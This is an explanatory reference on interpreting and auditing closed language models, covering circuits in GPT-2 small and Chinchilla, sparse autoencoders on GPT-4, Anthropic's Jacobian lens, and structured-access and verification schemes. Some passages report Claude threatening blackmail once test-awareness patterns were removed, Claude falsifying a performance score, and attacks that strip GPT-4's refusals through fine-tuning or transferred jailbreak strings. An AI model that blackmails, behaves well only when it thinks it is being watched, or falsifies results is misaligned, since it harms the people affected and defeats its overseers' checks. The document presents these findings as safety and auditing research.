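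Automatic explanation has become a routine step in research on other questions. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes giving GPT-4o ten examples that activate a feature strongly and fifteen that don't activate it at all, then asking it to explain the feature in fewer than 20 words. The examples that don't activate the feature can rule out an explanation that is too broad.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the results. *Beyond Top Activations*, a paper at a computer-vision conference in 2026, says it is unclear how reliable automatic explanations are, and warns that evaluations are unreliable if people see only the inputs with the highest activations. Some newer methods still have the weakness that Huang and colleagues found in 2023. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) tests each description on a few new examples that activate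 the feature and a few random ones. A feature that responded only to zebras could pass with the description "striped animals", because very few random pictures contain a tiger.

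## The gap between GPT-4's size and the models researchers could explain

OpenAI tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL by giving each one a label, but most of the labels were poor. Other researchers had instead picked one thing that a model does and looked for all the parts of the network responsible for it, which together they call a circuit. When GPT-4 came out, the most complete explanation of this kind was probably the one for how GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, chooses a name to finish a sentence.

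### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's attention heads. An attention head is a part of a Transformer that moves information from earlier words in a text to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, twelve in each of its twelve layers. The circuit has three main steps:

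1. At the second "John", one group of heads detects that the name has appeared before.
2. At the last word, "to", a second group picks up this signal and uses it to steer the heads in step 3 away from John.
3. Also at "to", a third group copies the remaining name, Mary, into the prediction.

A person could solve the task the same way, by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and writing down the one that is left. A few heads in the circuit instead lower the probability of the right name. The researchers guessed that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

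They found the heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence, then replaced one head's activations with those from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If this made "Mary" less likely relative to "John", the head mattered, and they next looked for the heads that supplied it with information. They also tested individual heads by simulating them processing a name. The heads from step 3 put that name among the five most likely next words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for the average head.

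#### How much of the behaviour the circuit covers

The main score was the natural logarithm of the ratio of Mary's probability to John's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to Mary being about 35 times as likely as John. Wang and colleagues then disabled every attention head outside the 26-head circuit by replacing its output with an average. The score fell only to 3.10, or 87% of the original.

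A circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete, because the network may have backup components. When the researchers disabled all the main heads in step 3, the score fell by only 5%, since other heads performed the same function instead. This may be a result of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Backup components would be a problem for safety work, because a harmful behaviour might continue after an engineer disabled the heads behind it.

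The researchers added these backup heads to the circuit and ran a harder test. If a circuit is complete, removing some of its heads should do as much damage to the whole model as to the circuit alone. This was roughly true when they chose the heads at random or removed a whole group. But when they searched for the worst combinations, they found some where the two scores differed by up to 3.09, nearly the size of the model's original lead.

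The circuit also leaves out the layers of neurons between the layers of attention heads. The researchers left these neuron layers running in all their main experiments, and when they disabled all but the first, the model could no longer do the task. The study did not determine what these layers contribute, so even this unusually thorough explanation is missing parts that the model needs.

It did let the researchers predict a mistake. Because the first step detects repeated names, a text that repeats both names should confuse the model. They tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle:

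| Text | How often the model preferred the wrong name |
|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.7% |
| With an extra mention of John | 0.4% |
| With an extra mention of Mary | 23.4% |

The second row shows that the added length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. Still, when an explanation correctly predicts a failure on text unlike the text used to develop it, that is good evidence for the explanation.

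The explanation is also narrow. It covers sentences built from 15 templates, and the score compares only two words. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49%. The rest went to other words, since "to" can also introduce words like "the" or "his". The circuit explains why the model ranks Mary above John, but not how it determines whether a name should come next.

### How Chinchilla chooses a letter

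In July 2023 a team at Google DeepMind tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), the team studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. They looked only at how it gets from the right answer to the letter beside it, not at how it determines which answer is right.

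Researchers could not have studied this skill in a smaller version of the model. On a standard set of four-option questions, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla got 26% right when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when researchers scored it on the text of the answers. The largest version got 68% right by letter. Lieberum and colleagues thought smaller models probably failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the skill is inherently hard to learn.

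Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads in 80 layers. The team found that 32 of these heads and 13 layers of neurons accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favor of the right letter. When they copied the activations of these 45 parts from one question into another, the model mostly switched to the letter correct for the first question.

Understanding what the parts compute was harder. The team concentrated on heads that find the letter beside the right answer and raise its probability. These heads apparently used both an option's place in the list, with B meaning "the second item", and something specific to the letters A to D. If place were the whole explanation, it should still work with random labels such as O, E, B and P, but with random letters the team's simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance.

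Lieberum and colleagues called this only a partial explanation and described their results as noisy and sometimes contradictory. They had found the last steps of the circuit but not most of the earlier ones. They also said the work took a lot of labour.

The study nevertheless shows that researchers could use some of these methods on a large model in 2023. They worked for DeepMind, which owned the model, and colleagues helped them adapt the company's internal software. DeepMind had not published Chinchilla's weights, so outsiders could not have run or repeated the experiments.

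### The gaps in size and coverage

Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how much larger GPT-4 was than these models. If the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is right, GPT-4 was about 15,000 times the size of GPT-2 small and 26 times the size of Chinchilla. If GPT-4 was only as large as GPT-3, it was about 1,500 times the size of GPT-2 small and two and a half times the size of Chinchilla.

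The more serious problem was how little of a model's behaviour had been explained. Everything the researchers needed to know about GPT-2 small was public, yet they explained only one choice in one kind of sentence. As an invented example, if a chatbot had 10,000 behaviours of this sort and a team needed three months to explain each, explaining them all would take one team 2,500 years, even if it knew GPT-4's parameter count.

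Researchers might explain many of a model's behaviours without explaining the model as a whole. Some of the heads in the name circuit were of a kind already known to help continue repeated sequences, but in the name task their output served mainly to mark where a name had appeared. Lieberum and colleagues warned that their conclusions about each part applied only to the kind of text they had tested, because the same part may do something else in another context.

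Coverage improved slowly even for the smallest models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used GPT-2 small and the name task, partly because researchers could compare new findings with what they already knew about the circuit.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To cover more of a model at once, researchers wanted a list of everything a layer can represent. A list of its neurons doesn't work well because so many neurons are polysemantic. For example, one neuron in a small Anthropic model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

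One possible reason is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are relevant to any one piece of text, so that they rarely interfere with each other.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these combinations. It takes the activations at one point in the language model, rewrites them as a few features from a long list, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. In the basic version, the two stages are:

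z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the list of original activations, z says how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The autoencoder learns the W and b terms by adjusting them to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose, so higher activations increase the loss.

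A made-up example with two neurons shows why the second term is necessary. Suppose the autoencoder has three features: "law", which activates only the first neuron, "music", which activates only the second, and "cookery", which activates them in the proportions 0.6 and 0.8. If the neurons' activations are 3 and 4, the autoencoder could rebuild them in two ways:

| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of feature activations |
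|---|---|---|---|
| Law at 3 and music at 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Cookery at 5 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 5 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, so the first term is the same for both. The second term is lower for cookery, the simpler description, but it also tends to make the autoencoder's features weaker than they should be. If λ is 1, the loss is 5 with cookery at 5 but only 4.75 with cookery at 4.5, because the lower activation reduces the loss by 0.5 while the resulting error adds only 0.25.

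Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features mean. People, or another language model, have to work that out afterwards, as they do for neurons.

#### Anthropic's one-layer model

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues showed in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the method could work on a very small scale. Their language model had a single layer with 512 neurons, while GPT-2 XL has about 600 times as many. They trained the autoencoder on 8 billion samples of the model's activations and focused on a version with 4,096 features.

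Many of the features had clear meanings, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. When the researchers forced a feature to a high value, the model wrote matching text. They also repeated the process on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and could make little sense of the results apart from features for single words and symbols. The clearer features in the real model therefore probably reflected something it had learned.

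To measure coverage, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and tested how well the model still predicted text. The reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's improvement to those predictions. A version with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. They advised caution about these figures because some features had no clear meaning and the last few per cent might need far more features than the rest.

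It is also unclear when such a list would be complete. With 512 features, the autoencoder had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, it had three, one of which responded mainly to base64 that encoded ordinary text. A longer list may therefore contain new concepts or just divide the old ones more finely.

### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

In June 2024 OpenAI published results from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reports that it had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens of text. Sutskever was a co-author, although he had left the company by then.

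OpenAI's researchers replaced the penalty on feature activations with a simpler rule that keeps the k most active features for each token and sets the rest to 0. The loss is then just the squared error, so training no longer shrinks feature activations. They also reduced the number of dead features, which are useless because they almost never activate. Anthropic had trained an autoencoder with 34 million features, of which only 12 million stayed active. In OpenAI's largest autoencoder, only 7% of features were dead.

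The autoencoder covered one point in GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network, where the model holds the combined result of all earlier layers for each token. The researchers replaced that result with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and let the remaining layers finish the prediction. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

A tenth of the compute may have meant only a small change in the loss. In the invented loss curve used earlier to illustrate OpenAI's forecast, cutting GPT-4's compute to a tenth raises the loss only from 1.2 to about 1.25. But developers pay enormous sums for improvements of that size, and the last improvements may include the abilities that people worry about most.

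The GPT-4 autoencoder preserved 98.2% of performance by the kind of measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, but Gao and colleagues explained why this figure is misleading. On this measure, 0% means deleting all the activations at that point. Doing so removes everything GPT-4 has computed so far and ruins its predictions, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues deserve credit for choosing a less flattering measure, although outsiders still don't know what 10% of GPT-4's compute amounts to.

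#### Features without a clear meaning

Some GPT-4 features were easy to understand, such as one that responded to phrases about people or things being flawed. But many activated with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to their usual meaning. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, said the company had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right.

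The scoring method from OpenAI's neuron project did not solve this problem, because it rarely penalised explanations for being too broad. Using GPT-4 to check for this properly would have been extremely expensive, so Gao and colleagues tried a cheaper method for GPT-2 small that describes features as short word patterns, but it could capture only very simple features.

Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy, and adding features improved accuracy less than it did for smaller models. OpenAI thought that mapping all the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. It trained the autoencoder on excerpts of 64 tokens, a few sentences at most, which the researchers thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

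#### What this meant for GPT-4's safety

The work showed that researchers can automatically find some human-recognisable patterns in the activations of a model as large as GPT-4. This was progress on intrinsic opacity. OpenAI hoped to use these patterns to monitor and steer its models, but it had not yet tested this on GPT-4.

The autoencoder research did not verify any of OpenAI's claims about GPT-4's safety. Even if the company had found a feature that activates on requests for weapons, researchers would still have to show how earlier layers produce the feature and how later layers turn it into a refusal. OpenAI said this would take much more work, since the autoencoder described only one point in the network.

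Failing to find a feature would prove even less. If none of the 16 million features represented deception, the concept might still be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. It could also be spread over several features, or missing from the text the researchers used.

#### What outsiders could check

OpenAI published its code, a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing features of GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Anyone could therefore repeat the method on GPT-2 small and test its features with new text. For GPT-4, outsiders could read passages that had activated a feature and judge whether the passages had anything in common.

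Without GPT-4's weights or an arrangement with OpenAI, outside researchers could not give GPT-4 a passage of their own and see which features it activated, switch a feature off to see what changed, or check the 10% figure. OpenAI also did not publish the GPT-4 autoencoder, which would have revealed how many numbers GPT-4 uses to represent each token, an architectural detail the company was keeping secret.

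### Progress and disappointment in 2025 and 2026

A list of features should help people do something useful with a model, and sparse probing is a common test of this. Researchers train a simple classifier on a few of the features, for example to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and compare it with a classifier that uses the model's ordinary activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) made this comparison on many datasets and found no consistent advantage for the features.

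This was a serious disappointment for people who hoped to use the features as safety monitors. A company with plenty of examples of requests for weapons may not need an autoencoder to detect them, because it can train a classifier on those examples. But an autoencoder may also turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a classifier can't do. Researchers were still testing versions of the method in November 2026, when *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared how well ordinary autoencoders and a variant performed on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic.

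In 2025, Anthropic went beyond lists of features by tracing circuits in its Claude models. In that work, a model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with what had happened inside the network, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) mention in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This supports Bowman's 2023 warning that a model's explanations of itself can be wrong.

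#### Reading words from Claude's activations

A model's written reasoning is still one of the main things outside evaluators can study, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published a method for finding some of what a model represents but doesn't write down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) calls this method the Jacobian lens.

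The lens estimates which words a pattern of activations makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations there, h, would change the activations in the final layer, h_final. They averaged the results over many positions in a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying a layer's activations by J estimates their effect on the final layer, and the model's own last step can turn that estimate into a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out words that the activations tend to produce across prompts.

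Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the list before Claude answered "8", although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", so the pattern helped to produce the answer.

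The most important result for safety came from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed a company executive. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed patterns connected with being tested, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour had probably depended partly on recognising the test, which nobody could have learned just by counting how often it behaved well. The experiment doesn't show how Claude would act in a real office, because removing the patterns may also have changed other things about the model.

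The patterns the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, and the basic version covers only concepts that match a single token. Its results are mostly unreadable for about the first third of the network. People also have to interpret the words it shows. In one case, the lens showed "realistic" while Claude was falsifying a performance score, and Anthropic thought this probably reflected an intention to make the false data look plausible. That reading is reasonable, but the word alone doesn't establish it.

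Outsiders can check the method more easily than Anthropic's claims about Claude. Anthropic released code and helped set up a demonstration on models with public weights. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated some of the findings on such a model, according to the introduction to Dehaene and colleagues' commentary, to which he contributed. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Other researchers cannot repeat the blackmail experiment because it used Claude's activations, which they cannot access.

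## Designs for auditing a closed model without publishing it

An auditor who wants to experiment on GPT-4's activations needs some access to the weights, but OpenAI does not have to give anyone a copy. Before GPT-4 came out, Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, proposed in *Structured Access* (2022) that developers let people use a model through controlled interactions, under set conditions. He pointed out that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can allow the use without allowing the copying.

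Shevlane thought it was much harder to control a model by publishing only part of it. Researchers at Microsoft released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. This kept out only the users who couldn't replace the code, because anyone who found a substitute online had full use of the model.

One of Shevlane's early examples of structured access was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API with rules on its use. OpenAI offered GPT-4 in much the same way, but it set up the service for customers rather than auditors. Shevlane also suggested letting academics run interpretability tests on a private model without seeing its weights, but OpenAI did not offer this for GPT-4.

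### Levels of access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes what researchers would need from such a service, based on a review of 66 papers on AI safety and interviews with 12 researchers. Casper and colleagues listed the audit techniques that each kind of access allows. The table combines the levels of access from both sources and adds questions about GPT-4.

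| Access | What the auditor can do | A question about GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send prompts and read the replies | How often does it refuse a given set of dangerous requests? |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model considers each possible next token | Did the second stage of training weaken the match between its confidence and its accuracy, as OpenAI reported? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Does it still know how to do what it refuses to do? |
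| Activations and gradients | Read and change the numbers inside the network, and measure their effect on the output | Does it detect that someone is testing it before it gives a safe answer? |
| Weights on a secured site | Run any experiment, including ones the developer did not plan for | Does OpenAI's autoencoder really preserve only as much performance as 10% of GPT-4's compute would buy? |
| Documents and training data | Read records, question staff and search the data | Which requests did OpenAI use for its 82% figure? |

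The first five levels each add to the one before, more or less, but documents and data are separate.

Missing documentation about a model can undermine an experiment. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publishing that the model had received no such training. Eight of their 12 interviewees complained about missing information of this kind.

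In November 2023, researchers at the University of Illinois who had early access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service reported that fine-tuning GPT-4 on as few as 340 examples removed most of its refusals.

#### How far white-box access helps

Access to activations is useful only if somebody can make sense of them. The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed agreed that interpretability was at a very early stage, and one was fairly sure that no method then available could support confident claims about safety. Bucknall and Trager recommended a research service that would not let users read or change a model's internals, partly for this reason and partly because the information is so sensitive.

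White-box access may not let auditors explain how a model works, but they can still use its gradients to look for failures. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 were developed on other models. The attackers used a public model's gradients to find a string of text that broke its safeguards, then tried the same string on GPT-4. An auditor with GPT-4's own gradients could search for such strings directly.

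Casper and colleagues also give an example of how activations might provide evidence that a model lacks a fault. Suppose an auditor worries that a model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. The auditor can only collect examples from outputs, but with access to activations, they can train a classifier to tell which kind of user the model is talking to. If the classifier can't do it, the model probably isn't using the distinction.

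The classifier would probably succeed with GPT-4, because a capable model that has just read "I am a conservative" is likely to represent that fact somewhere. The auditor would then have to find out whether the fact influences the answers, which is much harder.

### An example: coding problems in the training data

Suppose an auditor suspects that GPT-4 trained on a public file of 50 short coding problems.

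An auditor who has only GPT-4's outputs can compare its results on these problems with its results on newer ones, as Horace He and others did with Codeforces. The auditor can also give GPT-4 the first half of a problem and check whether it reproduces the rest, though its failure to do so would prove little.

Output probabilities allow a more sensitive test, which researchers at Stanford proposed in 2023. The auditor measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file with the problems in their published order, and then in 99 random orders. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order should be no more probable than the others, so it has only a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. The test misses problems that appeared in the training data separately or in another order. It also requires a service that returns probabilities for text the auditor supplies, not just for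 the model's own replies.

Fine-tuning might reveal more memorized text. The auditor could train GPT-4 to recite 25 of the problems and then give it the opening words of the other 25. If it recited those too, it must have learned them earlier, because the auditor never showed it the full text. Failure to recite them would again be only weak evidence that it had not seen them.

If activations differed between the suspected problems and new ones, that could be evidence that the model was trained on the suspected ones. But older problems may also use more familiar wording, which alone could produce a difference. Even a full copy of the weights would not prove whether the model was trained on these problems, since the weights contain no list of the training texts.

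An auditor can determine directly whether the file was in GPT-4's training data only by searching that data. The search would also show how many copies there were and whether they included solutions, but not how much they had raised GPT-4's score.

### A search service that returns only matches

OpenAI would not have to hand over the data for this. Bucknall and Trager mention letting researchers make a limited number of queries to find out whether a given text is in a dataset. Shevlane describes the general idea with the example of a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. For GPT-4, such a service could work like this:

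1. OpenAI computes a hash of every training file and gives the list to an outside party. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and it doesn't reveal the contents.
2. The auditor submits a single list of texts. It contains the suspected problems, some newly written problems that cannot be in the data, and some passages that GPT-4 has already recited word for word.
3. A search program runs on OpenAI's computers, looking for close matches as well as exact ones. The auditor has read its code, and the outside party checks that the files match their hashes.
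4. The program reports only whether each text has a match and how close it is.

The auditor submits everything at once because a series of queries could leak the data. If the service confirmed whether any string of 50 letters and digits was in the data, someone who knew the first 50 characters of a document could find the next one by trying all 36 possibilities. Repeating this would reveal the next 1,000 characters in at most 36,000 queries.

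Searching the files for the recited passages tests whether OpenAI has supplied all the data. If it had left out a random tenth of the files, and 50 passages each appeared in only one file, the chance of finding all 50 would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But a company that removed only the coding problems before computing the hashes would pass this test. The hashes show that nobody has changed the files since OpenAI handed over the list, not that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on exactly those files.

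The service would reveal very little that a competitor could use. OpenAI might still worry that copyright holders would demand to search for their books, and Bucknall and Trager expected legal barriers to sharing information about training data. An agreement that limited searches to test questions would address much of that concern.

### Verifying a training run through chip records

To close the gap in the search service, somebody has to connect the data to the model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to do this for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs:

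1. At random times, each chip saves a copy of the part of the network's weights in its memory and records a hash of it.
2. The company keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and full copies of the weights from many points in training.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners, read the hashes and ask the company for the transcripts that explain them.
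4. The inspectors check short segments of each transcript by repeating the training.

In the last step, they start from one saved copy of the weights, train on the listed data for k steps, and compare the result W′ with the next saved copy W:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

The left-hand side is the distance between the two sets of weights. The limit ε is small but not zero because chips introduce slight random differences even when they repeat a calculation. The check runs on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the inspectors learn whether the transcript passed without seeing the data.

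#### How many chips to inspect

If each inspected chip has a probability q of holding evidence of the run, the chance that s inspections all miss it is (1 − q)^s. Shavit gives an example with a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP, meant to catch runs of twice that size, roughly the unofficial estimate for GPT-4. Only the second half of such a run would leave evidence that it had passed the threshold, and that half would occupy 314 Nvidia H100 chips for a year at full speed.

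For a company with 100,000 such chips, that is 0.314% of the total. Each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, so a chip that spends 30 days on the run has a 95% chance (1 − e^−3) of holding at least one record. This makes q about 0.3%, and inspectors would need to check about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run. For a worldwide stock of ten million faster chips, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

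#### What the scheme can check

The scheme checks claims about how a company built a model, such as its training compute or whether its data included code for cyberattacks. Inspectors could also run agreed tests on the finished weights, but they would still not know why the model passed or failed.

Shavit's scheme is less suited to finding 50 coding problems in the training data. It counts a transcript as fake only if it differs substantially from the true one, and a few pages missing from trillions of words would probably not count. Shavit suggests having the chips record a hash of the planned data before training starts. This would force a company to plan its deception in advance, but it doesn't work when the data depend on what the model does during training.

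When Shavit wrote, nobody had found a reliable way to detect a forged training transcript. The best-known method for checking transcripts had failed against forgeries, and his inspectors would face a company that knew the real transcript and could spend heavily on a fake. The chips would also have to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Nvidia had used similar firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, to limit cryptocurrency mining, but in 2021 it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model of graphics card.

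Shavit's scheme came too late for GPT-4, which finished pre-training in August 2022 on chips that kept no such records. But one part of it, in which companies publish hashes of their training transcripts, needs no new hardware.

### Theft of weights and trade secrets

An auditor with enough access to activations could work out the weights. The neuron in the first section of this reference had two inputs and the weights 0.5 and −1. Suppose an auditor doesn't know the weights but sees that the inputs 2 and 0 produce an activation of 1, and that the inputs 4 and 1 also produce 1. The first result means the first weight is 0.5. The second means 4 × 0.5 plus the second weight equals 1, so the second weight is −1. A real neuron may have thousands of inputs and need thousands of examples, but the auditor can use the same examples for every neuron in the layer.

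Even output probabilities can reveal part of a model. In March 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that they had recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public API for less than $20. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists a lower risk of leaks among the advantages of black-box audits, and that risk is a fair reason not to give everyone deeper access.

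Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give it to a few auditors:

- Remote access: the auditor sends experiments to the developer's computers and gets back only the results. Somebody would have to settle disputes about which results are safe to release.
- A mock version: the auditor writes and tests the audit on a stand-in for the model and its data, and the developer then runs it on the real ones.
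- A secured site: the auditor works with the weights on the developer's premises and takes no copy away.
- Legal duties: contracts and professional rules punish auditors who leak, as they do in finance.

The risk of theft is a strong argument against unlimited remote access to activations, but a much weaker one against access at a secured site. OpenAI's researchers work with the weights every day, and Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors, so employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know.

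Some facts about a model could help a competitor even without its weights. Bucknall and Trager note that a model's size can become a target for others to match. They would give sensitive facts only to the most trusted researchers, who would promise not to pass them on. As with METR's evaluations, this could limit what the researchers publish.

### Auditing the company, the model and its products

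Some important questions about GPT-4 are about OpenAI's decisions. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, proposed three connected audits.

A governance audit examines how the company works, including who is responsible for risks and what records it keeps. Nathan Labenz knew that one of GPT-4's safeguards had failed but couldn't find out what OpenAI would do about it. A governance auditor could read the company's internal reports and interview its staff. A governance audit requires more access to documents, people and premises than the other two audits, and its full reports usually stay private.

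A model audit tests the model before companies build products on it. Mökander and colleagues suggest measuring at least its performance, robustness and truthfulness, and how easily someone can extract its training data. They want auditors to have access to the model's parameters and training data. One test they cite is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, but they warn that a good score on it doesn't mean the model will be truthful in a specialised field.

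In an application audit, auditors assess whether a particular product, such as a hospital's letter-sorting system, is legal and how it affects people. Black-box access is often enough, but the audit has to continue after launch because the effects may change.

Each audit informs the others. If the hospital's auditor finds that the system misreads Polish letters, the model auditor can test GPT-4's Polish more widely, and the governance auditor can check whether OpenAI acted on the report.

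In May 2023 Shevlane, by then at Google DeepMind, and many co-authors proposed a more specialised model audit in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wanted developers and outsiders to test whether a model could do serious harm, for instance through cyberattacks, and separately whether it was inclined to. ARC's replication test mainly addressed the first question.

### Auditors who depend on the developer

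All these designs work less well if the developer can choose a lenient auditor or stop inviting a strict one. Mökander and colleagues wanted auditors to be independent but also to cooperate closely with developers, and admitted that this raises reasonable doubts about their independence. A private firm that the developer selects and pays has a reason to keep its client happy. A government agency has less reason to, but it may be slow, and other countries may not accept its verdict. Mökander and colleagues also considered industry bodies, charities and international organisations, and did not choose among them.

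Bucknall and Trager suggested that a board separate from the company's own research could decide who gets access. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes special logins that give researchers deeper access than customers have. It also suggests that a neutral third party could decide which uses of a model to allow. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an access programme with an independent intermediary. An intermediary can stop a company from denying its critics access only if the company has agreed to follow the intermediary's decisions or is legally required to.

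#### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Researchers can also study a model without the company's invitation, as Martínez and Chen did with GPT-4. But testing whether a model will help with a crime may itself break the company's terms of use, and the company could then close the researcher's account or sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they acted in good faith, worked in the public interest and followed established rules for reporting security faults. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The paper argued that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time.

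Somebody has to judge whether researchers are acting in good faith, because criminals might claim to be doing research. The proposal would help most with checking claims about how the model behaves, and researchers could publish their findings without first asking OpenAI. It would not let anyone see GPT-4's activations or training data.

### Trials up to 2026

Researchers can already run white-box experiments on large models remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service led from Northeastern University, lets them read and change the activations of models hosted on its computers. This doesn't show that a company could safely offer the same access to a closed model, because the service was built around models with public weights, where theft isn't a concern.

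In 2024, American researchers tested ZkAudit, a system meant to close the gap in the search service. A company publishes hashes of its data and weights, along with a zero-knowledge proof that training on the data produced the weights. Such a proof lets others check that a calculation was correct without seeing the secret numbers in it. The company can then answer an auditor's question about the data, such as whether it contains a certain copyrighted picture, and prove that the answer is true.

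The researchers got this to work for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are tiny compared with GPT-4. Shavit had rejected similar cryptographic methods for the largest training runs because they add far too much computation.

The August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research was a partial trial of auditing on a company's premises. It showed that a company can let outsiders read confidential records and publish critical findings, but it did not test whether outsiders can safely experiment on a secret model's weights.

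Much of the other work in 2026 was still at the planning stage. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, held workshops on protecting closed models while outsiders test them. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* lists threats, relates kinds of access to their risks in a matrix, and recommends access for limited periods. RUSI (2026) restricted the work to evaluation companies and independent researchers, leaving out government regulators. Outside evaluators still typically had limited time, information and access to models. None of these trials let an outsider search the training data of GPT-4 or any comparable closed model.

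## Pledges and laws on outside scrutiny since GPT-4

An outside audit of a closed model requires either the company's consent or a government with the power to compel it. No government had that power when OpenAI released GPT-4. Over the next three and a half years, the British and American governments relied mostly on promises from the companies, while the European Union passed a law.

### The pledges of 2023

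The first promise came on 12 June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He did not say which models the promise covered, how early the access would come or whether it would go beyond an ordinary API. A company could arguably have given "priority" access by letting the government use a model before other customers on launch day. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what kind of data the companies had agreed to share.

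On 21 July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) summarises them under the headings of safety, security and trust. The first was to have insiders and outsiders attack the companies' models to find faults. According to PBS, the commitments also included some third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

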